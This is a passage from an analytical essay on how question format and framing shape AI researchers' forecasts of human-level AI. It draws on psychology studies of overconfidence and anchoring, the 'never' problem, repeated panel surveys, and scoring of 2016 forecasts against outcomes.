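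The students who produced ranges were significantly more overconfident than those who judged them (p = 0.004). The judges' stated probabilities were only about 10 percentage points too high on average. When the judges later produced ranges themselves, they were about as overconfident as the first group, so the earlier difference was not just due to the judges being more careful people.

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson had reported a similar contrast in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (1999), using one-sided questions such as how likely Burma is to have more than a certain number of inhabitants. The fixed-years form is also one-sided, since it asks for the chance that HLMI arrives before a given year. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin found in two more experiments that the overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged ranges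 instead of producing them.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for low and high estimates in answer to questions, some of them about dates, such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. The right answer fell between the two estimates much less often than people expected. Asking for the two estimates separately modestly reduced this overconfidence. AI Impacts asks for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates separately, so its respondents may be less overconfident than people who give a whole range at once.

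*When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports that people who saw 90% ranges often gave them only about a 50% chance of being right. The width of the ranges also changed little when the experimenters asked for a different confidence level. If AI researchers behave this way, the range between their 10% and 90% dates may be one they consider reasonable but would not bet on at four to one.

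People's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time, and knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates: What Does Expertise Buy You?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) compared information technology professionals with students on questions about the IT industry and the students' university, and found that the experts were about as overconfident as the novices.

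### What a small sample of memories does to a range

Hansson and colleagues explain the difference without assuming that people reason badly. They propose that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative of all such cases. Suppose someone remembers the populations of three Asian countries and uses the smallest and largest as a 100% range for Burma's population. If Burma is a typical Asian country, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four, so its population falls within that range only half the time. A computer simulation with real population figures gave nearly the same result.

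The same three memories distort the answers much less when the question asks for a probability. The share of remembered countries with under 75 million people is a crude estimate of the true share, but it is too high for some people and too low for others, so the errors roughly cancel over a large group. Errors in the ranges don't cancel, because a small sample usually misses the extremes at both ends, which makes most people's ranges too narrow.

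Researchers have no past arrivals of HLMI to recall, but one might imagine three ways it could happen. Current methods might be enough (8 years), they might need one more big idea (20 years), or slow progress in robotics might delay it (45 years). On the fixed-probabilities form, this researcher would put the 10% date near 8 years and the 90% date near 45, although a fourth scenario could easily fall outside that range. On the fixed-years form, the researcher would see that two of the three scenarios happen within 20 years and answer about 67%.

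If this explanation is right, the fixed-probabilities form should produce narrower ranges, with 10% dates that are too late and 90% dates that are too early. But it should have little effect on the group's 50% date, because the middle of three scenarios is as likely to be too early as too late.

For HLMI, both predictions fail. In 2023 the 50% date on the fixed-probabilities form was half as many years away as on the other form, and the 10% date was also earlier, when it should have been later. The explanation better fits the answers about truck drivers in the 2016 survey, where the two groups agreed on the 50% date and the fixed-probabilities group gave an earlier 90% date. It also fits many of the narrower tasks in that survey. So producing a range may well make people overconfident about AI, but something else must be affecting the HLMI dates.

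### Anchors and even splits

The years printed on the survey form could be shifting the forecasts. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. People had started from an irrelevant number and adjusted too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The years on an AI survey are stronger anchors than a number from a wheel, because respondents may assume that the surveyors chose sensible years.

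Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, describe a related effect. When people divide probability among several events, their answers shift toward an equal share for each listed event. If an analyst splits one event in two, the two parts together tend to get more probability than the undivided event did. People who know more about the subject show the effect less, but Fox and Clemen found it even in experts on decision analysis.

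The HLMI form asks about three years, which divide the future into four periods: the next 10 years, the 10 after that, the following 20, and everything later. Someone with no opinion who gave each period a quarter would answer 25%, 50% and 75%, putting the 50% point 20 years away. The median answers in 2023 were 10%, 30% and 50%. If one-fifth of each answer came from the even split and four-fifths from belief, the underlying beliefs would be about 6%, 25% and 44%. Correcting for the even split would make the fixed-years dates even later and widen the gap with the other form.

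Some respondents may instead see two outcomes for each year, HLMI by then or not, and start from an even split between them. This would pull their answers toward 50%. It could explain why the fixed-years group in 2016 gave truck drivers a 75% chance of being replaceable within 20 years, while the other group gave 90%. But it can't explain the answers about surgeons, where the fixed-years group gave 5% for a date to which the other group gave 10%, since 5% is further from 50%.

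The even split accounts for one odd result from 2019. Dividing the probability equally puts the 50% chance at the middle year on the form. For narrow tasks, that year was 20 years away in the 2016 survey and 5 years away in the 2019 survey. The fixed-years group's 50% date for writing a history essay matched it exactly both times. Faster progress in AI probably doesn't explain the shift, because the fixed-probabilities group's date moved later, from 7 years away to 10. But the groups were so small that one such match could be luck. If the even split also affects HLMI forecasts, a form with later years should produce later dates.

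Another possible anchor is zero. People may start from zero years or 0% and adjust upward too little, which would make their dates too early when they type a number of years and too late when they type a probability. This would explain the direction of the HLMI gap, and it would mean that the real belief lies between the dates from the two forms. But it should also have created a gap between the truck-driver midpoints, which were the same on both forms in 2016. None of the experiments above tests this explanation.

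### Accuracy on questions with known answers

A more direct way to choose between the forms is to see which gives better answers to questions that can be checked. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people state their uncertainty about a quantity by comparing it with a wheel that showed a chance of winning. People found either the value that matched a fixed chance or the chance that matched a fixed value. Fixed values, the equivalent of fixed years, did slightly but consistently better. The answers were more accurate and less often contradictory, and the method was a little faster and preferred by most participants.

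By that evidence, the 2023 date to trust would be 2057, not 2040. But Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recommended the opposite in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. They recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate. In one format, people gave the values they thought the result had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling at or below. In the other, they divided 100% among five ranges of values.

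Forecasters' scores in the first and fifth surveys were more strongly correlated with fixed probabilities (0.58) than with fixed values (0.26). Scores from the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in later accuracy with fixed probabilities and 17% with fixed values.

This is good evidence about how to find skilled forecasters, which is what Zhu and colleagues recommend the format for. It is weaker evidence about bias, because a format that made everyone's dates a third too early could still rank people in the right order. Zhu and colleagues also scored the two formats with different rules, and their simulations suggest that the rule for fixed values gives good and bad forecasters similar scores when events turn out as expected. This could explain some of the low correlation.

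In their fixed-probabilities format, some people also mistakenly entered values in reverse order, or values that rose and then fell, as if drawing a bell curve. AI Impacts had to drop similar answers from its surveys.

Neither experiment shows which AI dates are closer to what researchers believe. The differences in accuracy that Abbas and colleagues found were slight, while the HLMI dates differ by a factor of two. The test questions were also about quantities that are sure to have a value, such as the price of the dollar in rubles next month or the population of Burma, whereas HLMI may never arrive.

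### When the answer may be "never"

Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that machines will never do every task better than people. If HLMI does arrive, the researcher expects it on the same schedule as in the earlier example, with a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researcher's overall probability of HLMI by any given year is then 0.8 times the probability on that schedule.

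On the fixed-years form, the researcher can easily answer all three questions, giving about 19% within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 66% within 40. On the fixed-probabilities form, the researcher can give the first two dates, which are about 6 and 26 years away, but the third question has no answer because the overall probability approaches 80% and never reaches 90%.

People in this position have to improvise. Some write "never", and some type an enormous number. Others may ignore the chance of "never" and answer as if HLMI were certain to arrive. They would then write 50 years for the 90% date and, if they treated the other questions the same way, 5 and 20 years for those.

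A respondent with much stronger doubts can just write 0% three times on the fixed-years form, but the surveyors then can't tell whether that person expects the event in 200 years or never.

As *Forecasting AI Progress* notes, respondents may believe that HLMI will never arrive, but the gamma curve always climbs toward 100%, so fitting one removes any such doubt their answers record. If a researcher who never gives HLMI more than an 80% chance answers 19%, 40% and 66%, a gamma curve fitted to those answers matches all three to within about a percentage point. But the curve then passes 80% within about 60 years and 90% within about 80.

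### How much of the gap "never" could explain

Suppose that everyone on the fixed-probabilities form sets aside the chance of "never" and everyone on the fixed-years form includes it. If the chance of "never" is *n*, then for any year

fixed-years answer = (1 − *n*) × fixed-probabilities answer

In 2023, the curve through the fixed-probabilities medians reached about 82% at 40 years, while the median fixed-years answer was 50%. This gives an *n* of about 39%. The same *n* predicts fixed-years answers of 14% at 10 years and 31% at 20 years, close to the actual medians of 10% and 30%. This single value therefore reproduces most of the HLMI gap in 2023, including the earlier midpoint that the research on ranges could not explain.

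The fit is less impressive for other milestones. Here is the *n* needed to explain the difference between the two groups' answers in 2016:

| Milestone, 2016 survey | Years ahead | Chance of "never" needed |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 0% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 17% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 33% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 50% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 44% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 80% |
| HLMI | 40 | 40% |
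| All occupations (FAOL) | 50 | 70% |

The two figures for surgeons are close, as they should be if "never" is the cause, and the 2016 and 2023 figures for HLMI are also close. But few AI researchers can have believed there was an 80% chance that machines would never be able to do AI research. The 80% figure also contradicts the one for HLMI. Machines that can do every task can do AI research, so the chance that HLMI never arrives must be at least as high as the chance that AI research is never automatable.

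Answers on the fixed-probabilities form raise another difficulty. At least 85% of respondents in 2023 put the 90% date for HLMI no more than 100 years away. Taken literally, each of those answers leaves at most a 10% chance that HLMI never arrives. The explanation works only if many of these respondents read the question as being about when HLMI will arrive, assuming it does. That is a natural way to read a question about how many years something will take, but AI Impacts didn't ask respondents whether they had read it that way.

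Forecasters with better training may do the same thing. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In one question, the superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2100, which leaves about a quarter for later or never. In another, they gave a date for advanced AI, and their 90% range ended in 2120. If that range leaves out 5% at each end, they gave only 5% to anything after 2120. The two questions defined the event differently, so the forecasts don't strictly conflict, but they differ in the direction we would expect if being asked for a date makes people forget about "never".

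A survey can avoid the problem by asking separately whether an event will happen and when. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its panel of experts in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050. Someone who holds both views thinks there is only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050, but a reader who sees only the date would assume the chance was 50%.

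### Combining the formats

Nobody knows how to correct each format, so analysts combine them and hope the errors cancel. Grace and colleagues combine the two framings. Adamczewski also combines the questions about tasks and occupations, which he regards as two framings of one question because they should in principle produce the same forecast. More people answered the tasks question, so he resamples the occupations answers to give the two equal weight. This produces his preferred curve, which reaches 50% in 2073.

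He does this partly because readers of a survey with two headline dates 69 years apart can choose the one that suits them. Six of the seven citing papers that gave a date left out the FAOL date. They may have given only the HLMI date because it was the more prominent result, but anyone who learned about the survey from those six papers would not know that a much later forecast existed.

Adamczewski also advises against reporting only the year with a 50% chance. In one sentence, he would write that surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. With more room, he would add how widely the experts disagree. In his shortest version, they think it is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This is accurate but easy to misread, since the same curve leaves a 40% chance that it happens outside those years.

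Pooling the answers from the two question formats recovers researchers' beliefs only if the formats' biases cancel. In 2023, the HLMI forecast was 17 years from the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years from the fixed-years group, and the pooled forecast was 24 years. If the fixed-years group reported its beliefs correctly, the pooled date is ten years too early. If the fixed-probabilities group did, the pooled date is seven years too late. If both formats produce dates that are too early, the pooled date is less accurate than the fixed-years date.

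Some of the biases don't cancel when the two formats are averaged. In the experiment by Hansson and colleagues, students who judged ranges were less overconfident than those who produced them, but still overconfident, so averaging the two would leave some overconfidence. The possibility that human-level AI never arrives causes a similar problem, because one format may miss it entirely and fitting a gamma curve then removes it from the other.

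The objection is even stronger for tasks and occupations. Adamczewski's combined date of 2073 is 26 years after the published date for HLMI and 43 years before the one for FAOL. If one group misunderstood its question, the best estimate is the other group's answer, and 2073 is far from both. The combined date also depends on weighting the two questions equally. If every answer had counted the same, the tasks question would have had more than two-thirds of the weight, and the date would have been earlier.

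Adamczewski replies that the separate results should be available too, but scientists always combine things that are alike in some ways and different in others. He adds that earlier analysts who kept HLMI and FAOL apart still pooled the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. If differences in wording rule out pooling, they should have kept those apart as well.

He is right that the earlier practice was inconsistent, but this doesn't show that the pooled date is close to what researchers believe. A better defence is that pooling limits the possible error. Someone who picks one of the two HLMI forecasts could be wrong by 17 years if the other is correct, whereas the pooled forecast would be wrong by ten at most. This holds only if the researchers' belief lies between the two forecasts. Adamczewski himself is only moderately confident that combining tasks and occupations is an improvement,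 but he is very confident in showing the range of responses.

Pooling forecasts across people is better justified than pooling them across question formats. If each researcher thinks of only a few scenarios, individual ranges will be too narrow, but different researchers will think of different scenarios, so averaging their probabilities includes scenarios that individuals missed. The mean curve could therefore represent the field's combined knowledge better than any one researcher's range does.

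### Changing the questions instead

The psychologist Jon Baron, commenting in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), says that no mathematical method will consistently correct people's answers after the fact, but that changing how people approach the question might help a lot. He adds that he doesn't know this literature very well. The AI results are consistent with his view so far, because the apparent correction ranges from none for truck drivers at 10 years to a factor of five for AI researchers.

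Winman and colleagues proposed one such change, in which a computer shows a person a range, asks how likely it is to contain the answer, and widens or narrows it until the person's probability reaches the desired level, such as 80% or 90%. The person never has to come up with a range. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a simpler procedure, in which people give a low value, a high value and a best estimate, then say how confident they are in their range. This would be easy to add to an AI survey, but it doesn't produce a full probability curve or specify whether the best estimate is a median or something else.

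Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and had people rate the likelihood of each one in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*. This significantly reduced overconfidence in three experiments. For HLMI, the intervals could be the next ten years, the ten after that, and so on, with a separate box for "never". Respondents would then have to consider late dates they might otherwise overlook, and those who never expect HLMI wouldn't have to make up a year.

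Such a form would also encourage people to split their probability evenly among the boxes, as Fox and Clemen described. With six boxes, someone with no opinion might put about 17% in the one for "never", and with ten boxes only 10%. Haran and colleagues found that their method reduced overconfidence with both wide and narrow intervals. But a form can widen people's ranges and still move their midpoints, so AI Impacts would need to try several sets of boxes on different respondents before trusting the dates from any one set.

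## Whether answers hold when people are asked again or think longer

The three views predict different results when a researcher fills in a form twice. If researchers hold real but vague beliefs, their second set of dates should resemble the first unless something important has happened in between, and practice should make them less sensitive to wording. If they make up most answers on the spot, the dates should scatter, and wording should most affect the answers of those who have thought least about the question. If their beliefs are real but the format distorts them, they should give similar dates when they fill in the same form again, while a different form should shift nearly everyone's dates in the same direction.

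### The 49 researchers who answered twice

*Forecasting AI Progress* describes a late-2019 follow-up in which Zhang and her colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts across the two surveys. Each person saw the same definition of HLMI and the same form as before.

The group's pooled 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, its 10% date from 2037 to 2042, and its 90% date from 2105 to 2134. In the team's main tests, a shift this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it was not statistically significant.

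The passage of time doesn't explain the fourteen-year shift. People who gave the same number of years in 2019 as in 2016 would have moved their dates only about three years later. Under the 2016 curve, HLMI had less than a 1% chance of arriving before 2025, so its absence in 2019 was no reason to change the forecast.

The two halves of the group also behaved differently.

| Form | Question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
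|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities (27 people) | Years until 10%, 50%, 90% | 17, 47, 97 | 20, 40, 100 |
| Fixed-years (22 people) | Chance within 10, 20, 40 years | 2%, 10%, 22% | 1%, 4%, 10% |

Few people would answer 17, 47 or 97 years, so the 2016 medians were probably 20, 50 and 100 before the team subtracted three to make both columns count from 2019. If so, the median answers for 10% and 90% were the same round numbers in both surveys, three years apart. Habit would produce this result, but so would a vague belief, since three years is a small change to a forecast of 20 or 100. The fixed-probabilities group's answers showed no significant change overall (p = 0.86).

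In the fixed-years group, the median chances of HLMI fell by half or more at every horizon, and the mean chance within 40 years fell from 42% to 25%. This change was significant on its own (p = 0.03), but correcting for the two tests, one for each form, would raise the p-value to about 0.05.

It's hard to say what these 22 people could have learned that made HLMI seem so much less likely. Language models improved between the surveys, and a poker program beat top human players. The researchers whom Zhang and her colleagues first contacted in 2019 predicted earlier dates for 13 of 18 narrower milestones than respondents had in 2016. The 22 may have had discouraging experiences in their own fields, or the drop may be chance variation in a small group.

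Answering a second time didn't shrink the framing gap either. In 2016, a curve through the fixed-probabilities group's answers of 20, 50 and 100 years gave about a 37% chance of human-level AI within 40 years, while the fixed-years group's median was 22%. In 2019 the corresponding figures were 50% and 10%. But respondents had filled in only one earlier questionnaire, three years before, so they had little practice.

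### Steady averages and unsteady people

Zhang and her colleagues tested the 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 for an overall change, and found no significant average difference within people. The tests they describe don't measure how well each person's 2016 answer predicted their 2019 answer, which we would need to know to tell whether individuals kept their views.

An average can stay the same while everyone changes their mind. Suppose five people expect HLMI in 20 years and five expect it in 60, and then each group adopts the other's forecast. The average is 40 years both times, although each person's forecast has changed by a factor of three. Converse's respondents who answered as if by coin toss would also have produced similar totals in every round of interviews.

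We can estimate how much an average would move by treating each answer as a lasting belief plus momentary noise. If *B* is the variance of the beliefs and *N* the variance of the noise, the correlation between a person's two answers is

r = *B* / (*B* + *N*)

In 2023, the even-chance dates on the fixed-probabilities form had a total variance of about 0.90 on a logarithmic scale. If those answers were pure noise, *N* would be 0.90 and r would be zero. The average of 27 people's answers would then typically change between two surveys by √(2 × 0.90 / 27), or about 0.26, which is about 30% in either direction.

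With 860 people, roughly the number who used this form in 2023, the typical change would be only 5%. So a large survey could produce nearly the same date in two consecutive months even if every respondent had picked a new number at random from the same range.

Even if r were as high as 0.8, a person's answer would typically change by a factor of about 1.8, so someone who said 20 years might say 11 or 36 the next time. This change is nearly as large as the twofold framing gap. If one person gave different dates on the two forms, we would learn little about whether the form was responsible.

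### A panel that answers every month

In a larger repeat test, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of experts about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public.

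The Institute asked the panel twice, nine months apart, how large an effect AI will have had by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Each person's average level, weighted by their probabilities, changed by no more than one point for 74% of them, rose by more than one point for 15% and fell by more than one point for 11%.

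The 74% figure is stronger evidence of stable views if panelists differed more from each other. If their expected levels had a standard deviation of about 0.6, two unrelated answers would be within a point of each other 74% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, this would happen only about half the time, and 74% would be good evidence of stable views. Here too, a correlation would settle the question.

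The average also moved in the direction the news would suggest, rising from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The same people answered both times, so a change in the panel's membership can't explain the rise.

People who forecast AGI (artificial general intelligence) publicly also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published several dates. Of those who changed their forecasts during 2025, only one moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved to an earlier date, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who had both moved to later dates in 2025.

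Random guesses wouldn't all move in the same direction. But these forecasters read each other's work, and those whose dates haven't changed have less reason to publish again. The forecasters have also thought about timing much more than most AI researchers, so their behaviour shows that such beliefs can exist but not that they are common.

### What extra time does to the ranges

The median expert on the panel spends 44 minutes on five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spends 90. AI Impacts' whole survey takes about 16 minutes. The Institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, offers prizes for accuracy, and has panelists explain their forecasts in writing. If hurried guessing caused most of the spread in ordinary surveys, panelists should disagree much less than survey respondents do.

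There is little sign of that. Murphy and colleagues split the total variation on questions where panelists could give a range, using the variance rule from the two-respondent example. Panelists' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%. For HLMI by 2043, the share from disagreement was somewhere between 17% and 63%, based on the 2023 survey data.

In one question, the panel's experts forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The middle half of their best guesses fell between 9% and 30%. The median expert's own uncertainty was about as wide as this disagreement, with a 25th percentile of 9% and a 75th percentile of 28%.

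In April and May 2026, the Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

On this question, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if they do. On the same assumption, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports median expert dates of 2039 for a 25% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

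The year by which the experts give human-level AI a 50% chance moves from 2050 to about 2057 when the chance that it never happens is included. This is approximate because the medians may come from different people.

The middle half of the experts' forecast spans 26 years, from 2039 to 2065, compared with 23 years on the curve fitted to AI Impacts' fixed-probabilities medians for 2023. Experts who had more time, more money and a more precise definition gave a range about as wide as the survey's. This supports the view that the wide ranges reflect real uncertainty, although the two groups were forecasting different events.

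The panel's dates are also fairly late. AI Impacts' pooled HLMI date was 2042 in December 2024, even though HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour. The panel includes many people who don't build AI, but Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists and the other experts. The later dates may come from more thought, or from asking separately about "whether" and "when".

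### Wording effects in practised groups

The risk estimates that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude came from members of the public in the Institute's 2022 tournament study, not from the tournament's forecasters. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025) gives the two medians as 5% and 1 in 15 million. The group with the low estimates got both the example odds and a new answer format, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

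The next step would be to give both versions to the experts and superforecasters. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an Institute employee, speaking personally, guessed that the effect would be smaller for them, because most of the experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Both reasons are plausible, but the employee cited no test of either group. The employee also said that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that the Institute had begun a project on forecasting low probabilities.

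In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, careful forecasters kept their views when other people argued with them. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively. Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

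People who had made up their numbers in half a minute would presumably have been easier to persuade, though they might also have become attached to a number after defending it in public. Someone who resists an opponent's arguments could still give a different answer when the question is framed differently, so the tournament provides little evidence about framing.

### The dispute over what the panel was forecasting

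A dispute about the panel's first report shows that careful respondents can still misread a question. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They were then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. In their November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

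Bouchard points out that predicting a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The Institute asked the third question, but summarized it in a footnote as the second and reported the responses as if they were answers to the first.

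The three can have quite different answers. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This is the best answer under squared-error scoring, which titotal says the Institute used. Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Few panelists can have worked this out during the survey. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question.

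The Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, saying they can score a forecast about the panel in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepts the rest of the report, but argues that nobody can now tell which question each panelist answered.

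The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other objection. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can unload a dishwasher, so panelists who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose and may have taken that one as a starting point. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The panelists may still have had firm opinions about AI progress but attached them to the wrong question, which could also explain the gap between HLMI and full automation of labor. The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of this problem because its answer is a probability. But it is still about what most panelists will agree on, so someone who expects the panel to be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date than for AGI itself.

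### An experiment on the same people

The 2023 survey data could provide a first check on whether thinking about timing reduces the framing gap. If the 7.6% of respondents who had thought extensively about timing were spread evenly across the survey, about 130 of them answered the HLMI question, or 65 for each version of the question. That would be enough to show clearly whether there is a twofold gap among them, but only just enough to show whether their gap is smaller than other respondents'.

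A decisive test would give both forms to the same people. One group would answer the fixed-probabilities form first and the fixed-years form a few weeks later, and a second group would answer them in the opposite order. Two more groups would each answer one of the forms twice, to measure how much people's dates change when the form stays the same. The interval should be long enough for people to forget their numbers but short enough that little happens in AI. Any important news would affect all four groups.

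Afterwards, the researchers would show each person in the first two groups both their curves on one chart and point out any conflict, such as a 50% chance within 20 years on one form and 25% on the other. The person could keep either curve, draw a new one, or say they have no opinion. The results should differ depending on which of the three views is correct.

| View | Same form twice | Different forms | After seeing both curves |
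|---|---|---|---|
| The ranges report real uncertainty | Similar dates | Similar dates, with small shifts either way | People choose a curve close to both |
| Most answers are made up when asked | Scattered dates | Scattered dates that also follow the form | People choose almost anything, or say they have no view |
| Each format distorts real beliefs | Similar dates | Most people shift in the same direction and keep their rank order | Most people correct the same form in the same direction |

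About a hundred people in each group would be enough to tell a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.4. The researchers could use the same design for tasks and occupations, where the gap is larger and the two definitions give people a clear reason to change one of their answers.

In the last step, someone who had no view before the experiment might form one while looking at the chart, and the researchers could mistake it for an earlier belief. They could ask everyone again a month later, without showing them their previous answers, to see whether the new curve lasts. They would still have to rely on the first two rounds to tell when the belief began.

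The Institute's panel would be convenient for the experiment, because its members already answer questions every month. The report author who replied to Bouchard said the panel would include tests of framing, and asked for ideas. But panelists get far more practice than the researchers who fill in AI Impacts' survey, so a small framing gap on the panel wouldn't show that the gap is small for everyone. AI Impacts would need to run the same test on a few hundred of its own respondents.

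## Whether the ranges have matched events so far

Researchers' beliefs about AI can be stable and still be wrong. Comparing their forecasts with later events tests whether the ranges contain information about AI, and whether one form of the question produces more accurate dates than the other.

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If calibrated forecasters give the dates by which they think each of many milestones has a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving, about 10% of the milestones should arrive before their 10% dates, about 80% between their 10% and 90% dates, and the rest later or never.

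HLMI can't provide this test because it is a single event. The curves drawn earlier from the 2023 medians put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50% on the fixed-probabilities form and 29% on the fixed-years form. If HLMI exists by 2043, the evidence will favour the first curve by only 1.7 to 1 (50 to 29), and if it doesn't, the evidence will favour the second by 1.4 to 1 (71 to 50).

The surveys also ask about dozens of narrower tasks, 32 of them in 2016. If the ranges were calibrated and the tasks independent, between 21 and 30 of the 32 should eventually become feasible within their forecast ranges. But a full count could take generations, since the median 90% date for proving publishable theorems was 2106. A quicker test is to pick one date and compare the forecast chance of each task being feasible by then with what happened.

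Few people have checked whether the forecast ranges matched events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mainly by language models, say that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes for checking calibration.

### The 2016 forecasts, scored in 2023

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, did the most careful scoring. He used the median answers on the 2016 fixed-probabilities form to calculate the chance that each of the 32 tasks would be feasible within 5.5 years. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it in less than a year, so he allowed one more year and checked public results up to February 2023. The medians implied that about 9 tasks would be feasible, and he judged that 10 were.

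His table gives these totals:

| Chance within 5.5 years, from the medians | Tasks | Judged feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Tasks with higher probabilities became feasible more often, but the differences were smaller than the medians implied. For 13 of the tasks in the second row, the median probability was 10% after 5 years and 50% after 10, or about 14% at 5.5 years. Four of the 13 (31%) became feasible. For the eight tasks with a chance of 50% or more, the medians implied that about five would become feasible, and four did. This looks like mild overconfidence in both the low and the high probabilities, but with so few tasks it could easily be luck.

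Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each task's probability and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The medians scored 0.21.

A forecaster who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would become feasible, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that total in 2016, so the researchers deserve credit for medians that came close to it. The medians were less informative about which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, which worsened the score to 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The medians, rounded as he rounded them, have a correlation of about 0.29 with the outcomes. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in ten.

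The verdicts are uncertain too, since Levermore's 90% range for the number of feasible tasks runs from 7 to 15. He also warns that accuracy over five years may be weak evidence of accuracy over several decades. He scored medians, so the result doesn't show whether individual researchers gave well-judged ranges.

### Why early scoring misleads

Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 tasks a 20% chance that AI will be able to do it within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10. After 5 years, AI can do 20 of them, as the forecasts implied. Any task finished by then must have come before its 50% date, so someone who scores only the finished tasks will wrongly conclude that the forecasts were much too late.

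In Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared the 2022 survey's 50% dates with events up to 2023 and found that nine tasks had come early and none late. No task could have been late by then, because the earliest of the 32 dates was 2024.

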